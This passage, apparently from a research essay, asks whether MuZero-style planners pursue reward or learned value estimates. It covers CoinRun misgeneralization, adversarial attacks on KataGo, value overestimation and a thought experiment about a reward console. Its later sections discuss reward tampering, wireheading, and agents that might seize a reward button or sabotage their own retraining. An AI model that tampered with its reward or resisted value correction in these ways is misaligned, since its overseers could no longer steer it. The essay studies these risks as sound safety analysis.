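Some of this indifference could be accurate forecasting, since an agent that runs past coins earns less reward from them than one that collects them. But this can't explain the high values at the end of the level, because standing at the wall earns nothing once the coin is somewhere else.

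This experiment changes the coin and leaves the rest of the scene much the same, so, unlike a probe, it shows what the critic's output depends on. The critic had learned the same kind of shortcut as the robot in the corridor.

Langosco and colleagues changed the end wall so that the agent could walk through it. The critic gave its highest value estimate just to the left of the wall, where the coin had been during training, so an actor that followed the critic should have stopped there or come back. Instead, the agent kept going right all 114 times it reached the wall. The actor had apparently learned to move right, while the critic had learned to value being at the wall.

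This agent was model-free and did no search, so the experiment is evidence about value networks but not direct evidence about planners. It shows that an agent's behavior isn't a reliable guide to what its value network tracks. This matters more for a planner, because a search that used the CoinRun critic to score its leaves would tend to stop at the wall, which the actual agent never did.

A planner would also have a reward head. If the reward head had learned that touching a coin gives 10 points, a search that reached a nearby coin should prefer it to the end of the level, since no correct forecast in training could have been higher than 10. Farther from the coin, the search would rely on v̂ alone, and the agent would head for the wall.

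More varied training can weaken these shortcuts. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agent missed it much less often. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of each level during training was enough for the agent to handle coins placed anywhere.

In a maze game, the shortcut was harder to remove. Langosco and colleagues trained agents to find a piece of cheese in the top right corner and gradually enlarged the area where it could appear. The agents kept relying on location until the area was quite large, even though location no longer predicted the reward perfectly. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) examines a network trained with the cheese somewhere in the top right 5×5 squares. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent went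 to it in some mazes and to the top right corner in others. A trained network can apparently pursue a mixture of the reward and its proxy, though the maze results concern policies and might not apply to value networks.

### The missing test on a planner

Searches of the literature from 2025 and 2026 found no experiment that separates proxy from reward in an agent that plans. Such an experiment could train MuZero on CoinRun with the coin always at the end, then move the coin and record v̂, the predicted rewards and the chosen actions. It would show whether the value network and the reward head learn the same shortcut, and which of them the search follows when they conflict.

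The closest recent work is about training agents not to learn the proxy. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) starts from the fact that ordinary training maximises average return. If only one level in 1,000 distinguishes the proxy from the true goal, and all levels offer the same reward, an agent that follows the proxy loses at most 0.1% of the available return, so training does little to correct it.

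The alternative is to minimise the agent's worst *regret*, the gap between the best possible return in a level and the agent's return. A level where the proxy fails then counts in full, however rare it is. The paper proves that an idealised version of this training is robust against goal misgeneralization and that ordinary training is not. In experiments, agents trained with current versions of the method followed the proxy less often than ordinarily trained agents, but some still followed it.

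## What happens when search reaches states that the value network overrates?

A search can go wrong even when its value network is accurate on average, because it favors states with high estimates, and some of those estimates are high only because the network overrates the state. MuZero has several features that keep this problem small in familiar positions. But researchers have trained opponents that lead a superhuman Go program into positions it badly overrates, and neither ten million simulations per move nor retraining has fully protected it.

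### Why the highest estimate is usually too high

Suppose ten actions are all worth 0, and a network estimates each value with an independent, normally distributed error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The highest estimate is below x only if all ten are, which has probability Φ(x)¹⁰, where Φ(x) is the probability that a single error is below x. The expected value of the highest estimate is therefore about 1.54, even though each estimate is right on average.

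The overestimate grows with the number of candidates. The highest estimate is too high by an average of 0.56 with two actions, 1.82 with the full set of 18 Atari actions, and about 3.2 with 800 candidates. Statisticians call this the *optimizer's curse*, and in reinforcement learning it is also called *maximisation bias*. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015) proves that errors from any source, not just random noise, can push the highest estimate above the true value, even if the estimates are right on average across the actions.

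In this example the search's choice does no harm, because all ten actions are equally good. But suppose the program also has a familiar action that it correctly rates at 1. With one unfamiliar action worth 0, the estimate for that action exceeds 1 about 16% of the time, and the program then chooses it and gets 0 instead of 1. With ten unfamiliar actions, at least one looks better than the familiar action 82% of the time. With a hundred, this practically always happens.

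*Reinforcement Learning: An Overview* (Murphy, 2024) gives an example in which the error spreads to an earlier decision. An agent can end the episode with a reward of 0 or move to a state with many actions, each with a random reward that averages −0.1. Moving there is a mistake, but after a few tries, one of those actions will usually have averaged a positive reward by luck, so the agent gives the state a positive value and goes there.

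### What limits the effect in MuZero

MuZero scores an action by averaging the values of the lines below it, which is safer than taking the best line. If each of ten actions has 25 leaves below it, and the leaves have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1, the error in each average has a standard deviation of 0.2. The highest average is then too high by about 0.31, compared with 1.54 if each action had only one leaf.

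However, a network that misjudges one position often misjudges similar positions in the same way. If half of the error variance is shared by all the leaves below an action, the highest average is too high by 1.11, and adding more leaves cannot reduce that error below 1.09. The search also runs more of its simulations on lines that look good, which shifts the average toward overrated leaves.

The policy prior limits which states the search reaches. Suppose the prior gives one action a probability of 0.1% and nearly all the rest to another action, whose rescaled score is 0.5. Untried actions score 0, so under the pUCT rule the search first tries the unlikely action after about 44,000 simulations. MuZero usually runs 50 or 800, so the search never tries that action and the value network never evaluates the resulting state. (He et al. found that the prior also keeps the search where the learned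 model is accurate.) This protection fails if the prior also favours the overrated action, which is plausible because the prior learns from earlier searches that used much the same value network.

A longer search has more chances to reach a state where the value estimate is wrong, because it goes further from familiar play. In Gomoku, Guei and colleagues found that larger search trees contained a higher proportion of states past the end of the game, where the decoded boards were blurry. The value estimates for those states were still mostly right.

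A single extreme estimate can also distort how the search compares other actions, because MuZero rescales all its scores by the lowest and highest values in the tree. If the scores run from 0 to 12, two sensible actions with scores of 10 and 12 become 0.83 and 1. If the search then finds a leaf that the network rates at 100, the same two actions become 0.10 and 0.12. The exploration bonus stays the same size, so the search now chooses between them mostly by the policy prior.

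As Gwern argued, further training corrects overrated states that the program visits. *Maxmin Q-learning* (2020) tested whether overestimation is harmful in a small environment with one very random region. Overestimation helped when the region was valuable, because it encouraged the agent to explore there, and hurt when the region was not valuable.

But this correction stops when training ends, and it doesn't happen at all for positions that never come up in training games. In self-play, the same network controls both sides, so if it evaluates a position incorrectly, the two sides might never have a reason to play toward that position.

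### Steering KataGo into a lost position

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) looked for positions that the value network overrates in KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo learns from self-play much as AlphaZero does, and combines a policy network and a value network with tree search.

Wang and colleagues trained a second program, the *adversary*, on games against frozen copies of KataGo. The adversary could query KataGo's network on any position, but it could not see the weights. During its own search, it used KataGo's policy network to predict KataGo's replies. It first played early versions of KataGo that used no search. As it began to win, it played stronger versions, and then versions that searched more.

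The first adversary beat KataGo playing without search in 99.9% of games by getting it to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. A simple rule against early passing stopped this completely. Wang and colleagues then trained another adversary against KataGo with the rule in place. This adversary gets KataGo to build a large ring-shaped group of stones, then captures the whole group.

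This second adversary also beat the ordinary version of KataGo, without the passing rule:

| KataGo's simulations per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (policy network only) | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1,000,000 | 50 | 82% |
| 10,000,000 | 50 | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo with 4,096 simulations is much stronger than the best human players. Running ten million simulations takes more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. The adversary used only 600 simulations, and it loses to human amateurs. Its training took about 14% as much computation as KataGo's.

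In games it loses to the adversary, KataGo estimates its probability of winning at above 99% for most of the game. The estimate often collapses only one move before the adversary captures the ring. In some games it swings wildly before collapsing, while the adversary's estimate changes slowly and is less confident.

KataGo's fault must lie in its learned value and policy networks, because it searches with the true rules of Go rather than a learned model. The value network misjudges rings of stones, and the policy network probably gives too little probability to the moves that would reveal the danger, so the search rarely examines them.

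Wang and colleagues found signs of this in the network's internal activity. They compared two positions that differed by a single stone, so that the ring was complete in one and open in the other. The activity was fairly similar up to layer 25 but differed strongly in a few channels of layer 26. Training KataGo on ring positions changed the same channels.

Other Go programs share the weakness. Without further training, the adversary won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, another superhuman program. A Go expert who co-wrote the paper learned the adversary's method from the game records and won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He also won after giving the bot nine free stones at the start.

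These defeats are only partly an example of the selection effect, because the adversary's training did most of the selecting, not KataGo's own search comparing millions of candidates. KataGo then played into the overrated positions because its search rated them as wins. The experiment shows how wrong a very strong value network can be in positions that an opponent selects, but not how often a planner would find such positions on its own.

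In a reply to another commenter, Gwern argued that the KataGo results don't count against planning, because agents that don't plan tend to be even more vulnerable. The table supports this, since KataGo lost every game without search and did somewhat better as search increased. But it still lost most games with 10 million simulations, 10,000 times as many as in a typical search, so the convergence Gwern expects from a complete search would take far more.

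### Retraining KataGo

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its training games from positions in which the ring attack was under way. By May 2023, the retrained network, using 32 simulations per move, won all 50 games against the original adversary. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against retrained networks. It won 47% of its games against KataGo with 4,096 simulations per move and 17.5% with 100,000, still by capturing rings.

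Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of this defence along with two others. One was nine rounds of alternating training, in which KataGo learned to beat the latest adversary and the adversary then learned to beat the improved KataGo. The other replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. They trained new adversaries against each defended program:

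| Defended program | New attack | Simulations per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds | Ring, from the final round | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds | Ring, trained separately | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds | Ring, trained separately | 4,096 | 4% |
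| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, which doesn't involve a ring, KataGo needlessly gives away two stones as if it could capture one back, but the rule against repeating a position forbids the recapture. KataGo was trained with this rule, and its network receives an input that marks the moves the rule forbids.

Retraining did help. Defending against any fixed attack takes little computation, and during the nine rounds KataGo usually learned to beat each adversary quickly. Finding new attacks took 18 times as much computation as defending against them. The separately trained ring attack also nearly stopped working when the retrained KataGo had 4,096 simulations, so search and retraining together gave more protection than search had given the original KataGo.

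However, the training did not teach KataGo to judge rings in general. The new attacks use rings of slightly different sizes, or with different stones inside them, and Tseng and colleagues report that humans find them all about equally easy to handle. The retraining was like correcting the value estimates for the cells that the robot visited in the corridor example without replacing the feature that produced the wrong estimates.

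Convolutional networks are unlikely to be the cause, because the vision transformer lost too. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, because a program that trains only against an opponent that evaluates groups the same way may never play games that expose its errors on rings.

### Overestimation in planners with learned models

Planners with learned models can overrate states for another reason, and in this case the planner keeps the error from being corrected. The best evidence comes from TD-MPC2, a program that controls simulated robots. *EfficientTDMPC* (2026) groups TD-MPC2 with the MuZero-style planners because TD-MPC2 trains its reward and value networks on states that its learned model generates.

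TD-MPC2 plans by sampling many short action sequences instead of building a search tree. It scores each sequence by its predicted rewards plus the estimated value of the final state, and repeatedly shifts its sampling toward the high-scoring sequences. It then executes one action and plans again.

Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *TD-M(PC)²*, compared TD-MPC2's value estimates with the returns that its policy network actually earned over 100 episodes:

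| Task | Dimensions of each action | Value error |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper, standing | 4 | 15% |
| Dog, trotting | 36 | 231% |
| Humanoid with hands, on a slide | 61 | 746% |
| Humanoid with hands, running | 61 | 2,159% |

An error of 2,159% means the estimate was more than 22 times the true return. Percentages like this can exaggerate the problem when the true return is small, but the overestimates persisted without shrinking toward the true values.

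Lin and colleagues attribute TD-MPC2's value overestimation to a mismatch between the policy that the value network evaluates and the one that collects the data. The value network estimates the return from following the policy network, but the planner chooses the actions in the real environment. The planner usually does better, so it avoids bad states that the policy network would enter. If the value network overrates those states, the program never visits them and so collects no data that would correct the estimates.

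They illustrate this with a small graph that has two end states, one of which the value network overrates. From a start on the left, a planner that looks one step ahead finds a reward of 10 and always goes to the better end state. It never visits the overrated one, so the error remains. When the planner later starts on the right, it goes to the worse end state because of the same error. An agent that followed its value estimates would have gone to the overrated state at once and corrected the error.

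So training can fail to correct a value network's mistakes for as long as the planner avoids their consequences. This may be less of a problem for MuZero because its value targets come from its own play and searches rather than from a policy it doesn't follow.

Lin and colleagues' solution was to penalise the policy network for choosing actions that the planner would be unlikely to choose. This took fewer than ten lines of code. It greatly reduced the overestimation in all four tasks and more than doubled the average score on a set of humanoid tasks. (A version that simply copied the planner's actions did nearly as well on the two tasks where they tried it.)

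A planner's value network doesn't always overestimate returns. *Dream-MPC* (2026) tested value networks on a simulated running dog, using actions from BMPC. BMPC is a newer planner whose policy was much stronger than TD-MPC2's. BMPC's own network slightly overestimated the returns, while TD-MPC2's underestimated them. The underestimates were much smaller when TD-MPC2 had used its planner during training, which suggests that planning had helped it explore better actions.

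Another approach is to make the planner distrust uncertain estimates. Boyalakuntla, Liu and Boularias (2026), in *Beyond Policy Alignment*, extended Lin and colleagues' program, which has several value networks, by scoring the last state of each imagined line as

average estimate − η · u

Here u is the standard deviation of the networks' estimates, and η is a weight between 0 and 0.5 that rises when they disagree more than usual. Removing this penalty lowered the average score from 387 to 206 on a hard balancing task and from 466 to 296 on a hurdles task. This is weak evidence, because each version had only three training runs and the full program's scores had standard deviations of 255 and 200. The full program, which included two other changes, also did worse than Lin and colleagues' program on five of 13 humanoid tasks. Disagreement can't reveal errors that the networks share. If they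 all had KataGo's blind spot for rings, u would be close to zero in the positions where the penalty was most needed.

*Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?* (2026) tested selection more directly by carrying out the plans that two existing planners had considered. In a maze task with a small search, at least one final candidate succeeded in 90.3% of episodes, but the highest-scoring candidate succeeded in only 56.2%. These planners score a plan by how close its predicted outcome is to a picture of the goal, so the result isn't about value networks specifically, but it shows that a planner can find a good plan and then reject it for one with a better score. *Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models* (2026) describes the same risk, noting that an optimiser concentrates on action sequences that the learned score overrates.

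### Turner on optimising evaluations

Also in 2022, Turner argued that this effect is a reason not to build agents in which an *actor* proposes plans, a *grader* evaluates them, and the actor's goal is to find the plan with the highest grade. If the grader estimates how many diamonds a plan will produce, the actor aims for high estimates and values diamonds only as a means to them. A plan that fools the grader can get a higher grade than one that produces diamonds, so the actor has a reason to search for the grader's mistakes. Turner is about 95% confident that nobody will train a grader that is secure against an actor of similar intelligence.

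He compares two children. One cares about doing whatever his mother would judge to be hard work, and the other cares about working hard. The first has an incentive to fool his mother, or his own mental model of her, while the second does not. The second child can still choose a bad plan by mistake, but he isn't looking for plans that would mislead him.

Turner objects to only some uses of grades. Someone who thinks of a few plans and picks the one that feels best is using a grade to choose, but doesn't want the grade itself.

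MuZero's parts correspond quite closely to an actor and a grader. The policy prior proposes actions, and the reward head and value network grade them. Because the prior is trained on the results of past searches, it comes to propose actions that the reward head and value network grade highly. When MuZero chooses a move, no part of the program checks those grades against real reward.

However, MuZero does not aim to fool its value network, and it can't plan to study the network's weaknesses because its plans consist of game moves. It considers at most 800 lines per move, mostly close to its usual play. Turner himself expects the problem to be fairly mild when there are few possible actions.

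Turner defines a grader-optimiser by what motivates it, and by that definition it seems wrong, or at least premature, to call MuZero one. But a search that ranks candidates by estimated value will favour overrated ones whether or not anything in the program is trying to find them, and the problem grows as the search covers more unfamiliar candidates.

One critic replied to Turner that agents with values of their own have the same problem. Suppose an AI that values diamonds considers a cheaper manufacturing process that leaves some impurities. It has to decide whether the product still counts as diamond, and its search for cheaper processes is implicitly a search for errors in its concept of a diamond. The critic argued that strong selection leads to bad outcomes whenever the target is slightly wrong, whether the target is a grader or a set of values, and asked for a story in which a grader-optimiser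 fails but an agent with imperfect values could not fail in a similar way.

A defender of Turner's argument answered that the two agents respond differently to possible mistakes. An agent that wants diamonds has a reason to check a surprisingly good plan, because an error would mean fewer diamonds, while an agent that wants high grades would rather leave the error alone. The defender also distinguished between predicting a plan's outcome and scoring that outcome. An agent that wants its real outcomes to score well will want accurate predictions, but an agent that wants its plans to score well will welcome errors in prediction as well as in scoring.

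MuZero has no way to detect that a high estimate is suspicious, so it neither checks such estimates nor protects them from correction. During training, the losses provide some external checking. Once the weights are frozen, MuZero acts on a mistakenly high score whether the error came from the learned model, the reward head or the value network.

Another commenter defended optimising a learned evaluation on practical grounds. An AI that has no behaviour to imitate and can't practise enough has to plan with a model, and the model contains no real reward to plan with. The commenter accepted that the main danger would then be the AI exploiting errors in the evaluation.

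The KataGo experiments offer only limited support for Turner's advice. KataGo without search doesn't compare evaluations of plans, and it was the easiest version to beat. Turner would presumably reply that he doesn't have a bare policy network in mind, since it can't reflect on its own mistakes, but nobody has built a Go program of the kind he describes to compare with KataGo.

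## Would such a planner choose reward over the task that earned it?

Whether a MuZero-style planner would abandon its task for a larger reward depends mainly on whether it collected that reward during training. If it has only ever earned reward from the task, it will probably stick to the task even when a much larger reward is within reach. If it collected the larger reward during training, it will probably abandon the task, and its search may find routes to the reward that it has never taken. This can happen even when the planner's value estimates are perfectly accurate, whereas KataGo lost its games because its high estimates were wrong.

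### A console that pays 100

Suppose a robot earns a reward of 1 for each item it bins, and a console in the same room gives 100 per press. If γ is 0.9 and the robot bins an item every five steps, tidying is worth between 1.6 and 2.4, depending on how soon the next item goes in. Pressing the console at every step is worth 100/(1 − 0.9), or 1,000. Even a single press on the 20th step is worth 13.5.

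A planner that forecast reward perfectly would go straight to the console and stay there. It would be a reward optimizer in Turner's sense, because it would take reward without the task over the task without reward. (Strictly, Turner's test also requires that binning pays nothing, but disconnecting the bin's reward wouldn't affect a planner with frozen weights.)

### Before the first press

Suppose the console was under a locked cover throughout training, and someone removes the cover afterwards. The network never had a training target for a press, so its r̂ and v̂ for a press are extrapolations. Nothing in the loss favours a high estimate. The hidden state may not record the console at all, since leaving it out didn't increase the training loss.

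MuZero's Atari encoding makes a low estimate more likely. A return of 2.4 compresses to about 0.86, so every value target in training puts its probability on levels 0 and 1. To forecast a return of 1,000, the network would have to put most of its probability near level 32, but training has pushed the probability there toward zero in every state it covered. The network could still output something strange for a state it has never seen, but it would be very unlikely to forecast 1,000.

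If the network predicts no reward for pressing the console and a return of 2 afterwards, a press scores 1.8 and tidying scores about 2. The robot therefore keeps binning trash, even though a press would give it a reward of 1,000.

By Turner's definition, this robot isn't a reward optimizer, but its choice may only reflect ignorance of the console's reward. A notice on the wall stating that reward would affect r̂ and v̂ only if the network had learned in training to connect notices with rewards. If the room had contained other consoles during training that gave rewards of 1, 3 and 5, each with a label stating its reward, the network might predict 100 from a label reading 100, and the robot might go to that console without ever having pressed it.

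Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, gives a similar example about himself. He has never taken cocaine, and though he is confident that it would produce intense feelings, imagining it leaves him mostly indifferent, because reading about a drug does little to retrain the parts of the brain that evaluate plans. In *Reward button alignment*, he considers an AI whose reward comes from a button on a wall. He says its developers would have to press the button a few times before the AI wanted more presses, because telling it about the button wouldn't be enough.

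### After one press

Now suppose the console had no cover, and the robot pressed it once in training because MuZero samples its moves. The observed reward of 100 becomes the target for r̂ at that step. With ten-step value targets, it also raises the targets for the states before the press, to about 100 for the state just before it and about 39 for the state ten steps from the reward. Bootstrapping can then spread the higher values to earlier states.

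The policy prior, by contrast, learns from the search that preceded the press, and that search probably favoured another action. The first updates may therefore lower the prior's probability of pressing the console, even while the reward head learns to predict a reward of 100 for doing so. The prior begins to favour pressing only after new searches, using the updated predictions, have visited that action more often.

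A policy-gradient agent would respond to the same event almost the opposite way. REINFORCE would immediately push up the probability of the press, about 50 times as hard as for an action followed by a return of 2. It would also reinforce every step of the route to the console, including any detours. But it wouldn't learn a model of where actions lead. If the robot later started on the other side of the console, the robot would reach it only by luck, or because the network treated the new situation like the old one.

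MuZero can do better because it can combine the remembered reward with routes it has never taken. Suppose the robot is on the unfamiliar side, two moves away from being able to press the console. If the learned model predicts the moves correctly and r̂ predicts a reward of 100 for the press, that sequence scores at least 0.9² × 100, or 81. With five possible actions there are 125 sequences of three, so a search with 50 simulations could miss it. But higher values near the console would help guide the search, and the robot searches again at every step, so it has more chances to find the sequence.

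One press might not be enough for the network to learn this. MuZero's Atari memory holds 25 million positions, and only a few would involve the press. But Schrittwieser and colleagues made the Atari version train more often on positions whose returns it had badly mispredicted, which would favour the press. The reward head could still learn something false, for instance that standing in that corner gives a reward of 100, because a single example fits many explanations.

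There is some evidence on how well MuZero adapts when reward changes in one place. *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (2022) describes a test in which an agent first learns to head for one end state, T1. The rewards then change so that another end state, T2, becomes better, but the agent gets new experience only near T1. An agent that adapts fully then heads for T2 from everywhere, including places it hasn't visited since the change.

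*The LoCA Regret* (2020) reports that MuZero did much better on the mountain-car task than Sarsa(λ), a model-free method, but was still "a fair amount away from ideal model-based behavior". The paper suggests that training the model partly on the agent's current behaviour may make it slower to adapt, though it calls for more experiments to find the cause.

This is only one simple task. The agent had to learn that a familiar goal was no longer the best, whereas the robot would have to learn that an unfamiliar one is better. *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* also warns that the measure can depend heavily on details of the test. Still, the result suggests that after one press, the robot would go to the console from some new places but not from others.

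In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner accepts that pressing the reward button early is a problem, because an AI that hits it while exploring becomes more likely to hit it again. He advises keeping the button away from the AI until it can model the effects of pressing it, just as one would keep cocaine away from a baby.

### The press or the reward?

A robot that leaves its trash to press the console chooses reward over the task, but it may still not be pursuing reward as such. One could test this by freezing the robot's weights and cutting the console's wire. The reward head would still predict 100 per press, so the robot would keep pressing while earning no reward and putting no trash in the bin. If a hidden lever now gave the 100 reward instead, the robot would ignore it. The robot therefore fails the "reliably" part of Turner's definition, even though it chose reward over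 the task while the wire was connected.

Byrnes expects something similar in more capable systems. He argues that an AI trained with a reward button would want the button pressed, because the press is conspicuous and comes just before every reward. In *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, he argues that this desire might not spread to the reward signal itself, because training changes the agent's desires only when its predictions are wrong. Once the agent correctly predicts reward from the press, learning about the wire behind the button produces no error, so the wire doesn't become desirable.

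He calls this effect "Finders Keepers", and it applies to MuZero's reward head too. If the head correctly predicts 100 from an observed press, its error is zero, so training on that loss won't shift its prediction to the wire.

A commenter on *Reward button alignment* doubted that a much smarter system would keep wanting the button. The commenter argued that human addicts often want to stop wanting the drug, or want a better one, so the AI might likewise try to remove its desire for the button, or come to seek the internal state that a press produces. Byrnes answered that people want to quit because they have other drives that compete with the drug, whereas his proposal removes the AI's other drives first. The robot's only competing reward is 1 per item, compared with 100 per press.

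Byrnes also distinguishes a weak drive toward reward (wanting more reward when other things are equal) from a strong one (wanting nothing else). He thinks nearly all people have at most the weak kind. Turner similarly guesses that most people would choose the pleasure of pizza without the pizza over pizza without the pleasure. But in a planner that adds everything into one number, even a weak drive outweighs the other goals if the reward is large enough. If the robot gave real weight to tidiness and cut the weight of the console's reward by 90%, a press would still add 10 points, compared with 1 for an item.

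### Byrnes's argument about learned value functions

Byrnes describes model-based reinforcement learning as an agent with desires and a "little demon" that edits them. In MuZero, one of his examples, the desires correspond to the value network and the reward head, and the demon to the training algorithm. The demon compares the reward signal with what the agent expected and adjusts the desires to reduce the difference. It has to use simple rules because it doesn't understand the world or what the desires mean. The agent and demon together form a system that maximises reward, but the agent alone plans for whatever it currently desires.

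On this view, the planner has no way to check an imagined future against the real reward function, so it isn't trying to maximise reward. Byrnes thinks a future artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with broadly human abilities, would face the same limit. For example, it might consider inventing a new kind of microscope from a half-formed idea. He can't imagine a reward function that could evaluate such an abstract plan from outside, but a learned value function easily could.

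One could object that the learned function will eventually converge on the real one. Byrnes says this depends on the algorithm and the environment, and he expects it to fail for an AGI, for reasons that also apply to the robot:

- The world changes. Someone may install the console after the robot has finished training.
- There are too many possible actions to try them all. A robot that never happens to press the console learns nothing about what it pays.
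- Some actions can't be undone. If the first press wrecked the robot's gripper, it could never find out what a second one was worth.

Byrnes doesn't want the value function to match the reward signal perfectly, because that would lead the AI to take control of the signal, which he considers dangerous. But developers use reward to shape what the AI wants, so they need some convergence between the two. Byrnes calls this a Catch-22.

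In a forum discussion of Turner's claim, one commenter took the opposing view that it is fair to call reward the optimization target for agents that plan by optimizing a reward function. The commenter also disliked the yes-or-no framing, comparing it to asking whether a training method converges, which depends on many factors. Byrnes replied that planners usually query a learned value function instead, and that even AlphaZero does so except when the game is about to end.

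Another participant took a middle position, saying that we can fairly describe a system as optimising for reward if its tree search relies on a module trained to predict reward. This leaves aside the worry that the module has learned something else. Seth Herd, answering *When is reward ever the optimization target?*, also thinks reward is the target for some AI systems.

Each side is right about a different planner. The commenter's description fits a robot with an exact simulator that includes the console's rewards. That robot would head for the console the first time its search reached it, even if it had never pressed it. A MuZero-style robot that had never pressed the console could run the same search and carry on tidying. Gwern's comparison of the network to a cache doesn't help here, because no earlier search had worked out the value of a press. The worry that the middle position leaves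 aside therefore accounts for the whole difference between a score of about 2 and one of 1,000.

After many presses, the disagreement matters much less in practice. The value network's predictions then match the reward the console actually gives, so the robot goes to the console whether we describe it as planning for reward or for a learned estimate of reward.

### If the robot could foresee its own retraining

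Turner's argument that an intelligent robot would leave the button alone assumes that the robot can foresee how it would change if it pressed the button. The robot would judge that future by its current value estimates, so whether it presses the button depends on what those estimates track.

Suppose the robot's present value estimates track only binned items. A press takes one step, which reduces the value of tidying from 2 to 1.8. If the robot foresees that the press will retrain it into a robot that does nothing but press, the plan scores 0, so the press lowers the score by 2 instead of 0.2. But if the present estimates predict reward, a single press followed by tidying scores 101.8, while becoming a robot that only presses scores 1,000, so foresight makes the console more attractive. Turner's conclusion therefore holds only if training has already given the robot values about trash, which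 he expects.

Standard MuZero can't make either calculation. Its hidden states represent the robot's situation, not the network's weights, and the search evaluates every imagined state with the same weights. It can simulate pressing the console five times in a row, but it can't represent that the first press would change how the robot evaluates the fifth.

So standard MuZero never reaches the stage at which Turner would let an AI near the button. It also lacks a motive suggested by Quintin Pope, who helped Turner develop the essay's ideas. Pope remarked that an AI that understood the button would probably want to control it, to stop anyone from changing its values in ways it didn't endorse. He described this as seeking power rather than reward. Byrnes similarly expects that an agent aware of its demon would, by default, try to sabotage the demon.

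### Predicting reward signals or applying a reward function

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two ways for a planner to use reward. It can predict the reward signals it will receive and choose the policy with the highest expected sum:

E[R₁ + R₂ + …]

Or it can predict only the future states and score them with the reward function it has at the time of planning:

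E[ρ(S₁) + ρ(S₂) + …]

Here Rᵢ is the reward signal i steps ahead, Sᵢ is the state at that point, and ρ is the current reward function. The two sums can differ when the planner's actions change the reward function.

In an example from Everitt and colleagues, an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants diamonds, but the reward function initially gives 1 for each rock and −1 for each diamond. Walking past the user corrects the function, and the agent can flip the sign of either value by standing on a special square. The best policy for an agent that predicts reward signals is to set both values to 1 and collect everything.

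An agent that applies its current reward function behaves differently depending on whether it foresees that a new function would change its later actions. If it foresees this, it avoids both the user and the special squares, and collects rocks. If it ignores that effect, it has no reason to avoid the user or flip the rewards, and it collects diamonds as intended.

Everitt and colleagues don't classify MuZero, but its training resembles that of the agent that predicts reward signals. r̂ is trained to predict whatever number the environment returned, regardless of what caused it. MuZero never gets a reward function to apply to imagined states. If its training games included flipped payments, r̂ would learn to predict them.

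When MuZero chooses an action, however, it looks more like an agent that judges the future by its current utility function. It scores every imagined future with its present network and does not account for how that network might change. Byrnes thinks planners with learned evaluations are closer to this kind of agent, except that training keeps adjusting the function toward reward.

For the console, the scores would be roughly as follows, if the robot's original reward function counts only binned items and the console changes the signal from outside:

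| Planner | Tidying forever | Pressing forever |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts reward signals correctly | 2 | 1,000 |
| Applies the original reward function | 2 | 0 |
| MuZero-style, never pressed the console | 2 | Unknown, probably 2 or less |
| MuZero-style, pressed it often in training | 2 | Close to 1,000 |

A MuZero-style planner therefore starts out behaving like the second planner and, with experience of the console, comes to behave like the first. A planner that applied the original function would keep tidying no matter how often it had used the console.

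If the designers had included the console's reward in the reward function, the second planner would press too. Everitt and colleagues point out that whether an action counts as tampering depends on what the designers intended, which can't be determined from the environment alone. The target for MuZero's reward head is 100 whether or not the designers intended that reward.

Their results are also about incentives. They show when an agent that plans well would have a reason to tamper, but say only that an agent predicting reward signals may have one. They set aside the possibility that a trained network pursues something other than the objective its designers gave it. By this analysis, a robot that has never pressed the console can have an incentive to press it even if none of its value estimates reflect that incentive.

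An agent can also tamper with the information it receives instead of the reward function. In another example from Everitt and colleagues, the agent can in effect tape pictures of diamonds to its own camera lens. Ring and Orseau studied a general version of this, the delusion box, which lets an agent increase its observed reward. According to Hibbard's *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* (2013), they showed that reinforcement-learning agents would choose to use it.

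Hibbard proposed calculating reward from the agent's beliefs about the world instead of from its raw observations. Everitt and colleagues explain that this can work if the agent's model learns to predict future observations. Pictures of diamonds covering a camera lens may come off, so the model has to track where the real diamonds are to predict what the camera will show. MuZero's model, however, learns to predict only rewards, values and policies. If the robot's reward came from a camera that checked for a tidy floor, a picture of a tidy floor would earn the same reward as a tidy floor. As long as the picture stayed up, MuZero could make its predictions without recording the trash behind it in its hidden state.

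## Which design choices give real reward or learned value more weight?

Real reward carries the most weight when a program can check finished results while it searches, as AlphaProof does with mathematical proofs. Learned value carries the most weight in programs like MuZero, which search a learned model and must act long before the outcome is known. Some agents act without searching, so neither quantity ranks their actions directly.

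The table compares eight systems. Gumbel MuZero and EfficientZero V2 are later versions of MuZero. A Dreamer agent trains its policy on futures that a learned model generates, then acts using only that policy. AlphaProof is DeepMind's theorem prover. The last row is Llama2-7B, a language model from Meta, with tree search added.

| System | Rules used in the search | Does real reward enter the search? | Where learned value enters | Does it search when it acts? |
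|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | True rules | Yes, where a line ends the game | Every other leaf | Yes |
| AlphaProof | True rules, from a proof checker | Yes, where a line completes a proof | Unfinished proofs | Yes |
| MuZero | Learned model | No | Every leaf | Yes |
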